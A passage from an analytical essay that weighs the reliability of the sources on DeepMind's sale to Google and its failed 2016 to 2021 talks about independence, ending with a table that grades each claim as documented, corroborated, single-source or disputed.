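Mallaby's account of the talks is probably more reliable on terms and figures than on motives. The term sheets, sums of money and Google's marked-up draft all existed on paper, and Mallaby had access to internal DeepMind documents. If he saw these papers, his figures are probably accurate, even though nobody else has published them. Such documents are weaker evidence of what someone wanted or feared, because a document written by one side in a negotiation records only that side's impression of the other.

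Mallaby reports that Pichai objected to the plan in November 2016. A DeepMind memo from that month could confirm that he objected, but would be unlikely to show why. He may have wanted DeepMind's research for Google's products, doubted that the deal was fair to shareholders, or not wanted to lose an important team just after announcing that Google would put AI first. Pichai's public writing supports the first explanation but does not mention DeepMind's request to leave.

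People also tend to judge the other side's motives by the outcome. DeepMind's leaders lost the argument, and Pichai later took charge of Alphabet and merged their lab with Google Brain. In hindsight, they could easily see his 2016 objection as the start of a long campaign to absorb them, when it may have been one executive's reasonable question about an expensive and unusual deal.

Stories about the 2014 sale are older still. Most of Mallaby's witnesses were recalling it about a decade later, and the best stories, such as an offer over dinner or a bluff, are the ones people have told most often. Retelling a story helps people remember it, but they also tend to embellish it. People don't usually take minutes at dinner, so unless someone wrote a note that night, readers have only the diners' memories.

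A bluff is especially hard to verify because only the person bluffing knows what he would have done if the other side had refused. If the founders told Google in late 2013 that they could manage without a buyer, DeepMind's bank balance shows that this was true for at least the next year or two. If they hinted that they would sell to someone else, whether they were bluffing depended on how good the rival offer was and how willing they were to accept it, and DeepMind's financial accounts don't show either.

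Hassabis also has a lot at stake in how people remember these events. He holds posts at Google DeepMind and Alphabet and, according to Axios, still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. All three positions depend on the company he was negotiating against. This might lead him to soften his criticism of Pichai, but it also makes his attempt to leave Google more believable. He disliked Mallaby's chapter on the attempt, so he is unlikely to have invented it to impress anyone.

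### What Google has said

Google has said very little publicly about the negotiations. In the main on-the-record statement, a DeepMind spokesperson confirmed to The Verge in May 2021 that discussions had taken place. The statement does not mention a term sheet, an outside investor, a board with independent members or who ended the talks.

The statement makes the talks sound like a friendly search for the best arrangement, whereas the Journal's sources described a request that Google refused. Both could accurately describe the same meetings. DeepMind had no reason to embarrass its owner after losing, nor did employees upset about the result have any reason to make the talks sound friendly.

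The public learned of Google's financial objection from the Journal's unnamed sources. Hodson had reported something similar two years earlier, when nobody was trying to explain why the talks had failed. He wrote that AI researchers were privately wondering whether DeepMind would be "Porated", a joke about Ruth Porat, Alphabet's chief financial officer, who had a reputation for cutting costs at loss-making subsidiaries. His report suggests that Google's concern about money was more than an excuse invented in 2021, though it does not show that Porat opposed independence.

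Harrison is the only Google negotiator whose recollections appear in the published excerpts, and his account of the sale is more useful than any official statement. A similar interview with Pichai or Drummond would do more to balance the history than more interviews with DeepMind's founders.

### The effect of hindsight

Hassabis told his biographer that he had first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", meaning nobody would have to rely on anyone's good intentions. He later put his energy into "creating real trust", according to quotations in an essay for Transformer by Alex Turner, the former DeepMind researcher.

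This makes the change sound like a decision Hassabis reached by considering how to keep AI safe, but once Google had refused him legal guarantees, building trust was the main option he had left unless he resigned. People often come to prefer what they were able to get, and Hassabis may have done so without noticing, even if his account is honest.

Turner disputes that the new approach worked. He argues that Hassabis had a seat at the table for every contract the essay discusses, and asks what he has achieved with it. Turner is not neutral either, since he resigned over Google's work for the Pentagon, but his question is a useful test of Hassabis's memory because the answer depends on Google's later conduct rather than on anyone's recollection of 2017.

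Hodson's 2019 article has the opposite bias and overestimates DeepMind's independence, perhaps because some of his sources still hoped to win it. It ends by imagining that Hassabis might build AGI "right under Google's nose but beyond its control", but two years later the talks were over and Google's executives were reviewing DeepMind's work. Accounts written after 2021 may overcorrect and treat the founders' defeat as inevitable, although two term sheets suggest that a deal was possible.

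Hodson is therefore the better guide to what insiders believed before the outcome was known, and Mallaby is the better guide to the sequence of offers, at least where he used documents. Both rely mostly on sources from DeepMind's side, so their agreement on points from those sources is weaker evidence than agreement between independent accounts would be.

### Grading the central claims

In the table below, "documented" means that an official filing or other public document supports the claim. "Independently corroborated" means that at least two sources support it and probably do not depend on the same witness. "Single-source" means that the claim comes from one account, or from several that may all go back to the same people. "Disputed" means that the sources conflict.

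| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's nominees replaced all of DeepMind's directors on 24 January 2014 | Documented | The register and DeepMind's 2014 accounts agree |
| DeepMind raised about £2 million in its first round | Documented | The 2011 accounts show £1.99 million of paid-in capital |
| The founders always held a board majority before the sale | Disputed | DeepMind's spokesperson said so, but the register shows three seats of six in 2013 |
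| Google agreed to an ethics and safety board as part of the sale | Independently corroborated | The Information reported it at the time, and Harrison later recalled the founders' terms from Google's side |
| The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement gave a board control of any AGI | Single-source | One anonymous person told Hodson; Harrison's memory of a contract gives partial support |
| Google promised not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes | Single-source | Three accounts report it, but all of them may go back to DeepMind's founders |
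| Hassabis and Page agreed on a term sheet in 2016 | Single-source | Only Mallaby reports it, though he had access to internal documents |
| Pichai opposed independence because he wanted DeepMind's AI for Google | Single-source | Mallaby reports the objection; the motive is an inference |
| A term sheet in 2018 promised DeepMind $15 billion over ten years | Single-source | Only Mallaby reports it, and neither company has confirmed the figure |
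| The founders sought a structure like a nonprofit's | Independently corroborated | Suleyman and the Journal's sources describe it, and DeepMind Labs is possible documentary support |
| Google ended the talks in April 2021 | Single-source | The date comes from the Journal, but many staff heard the announcement and DeepMind did not deny it |
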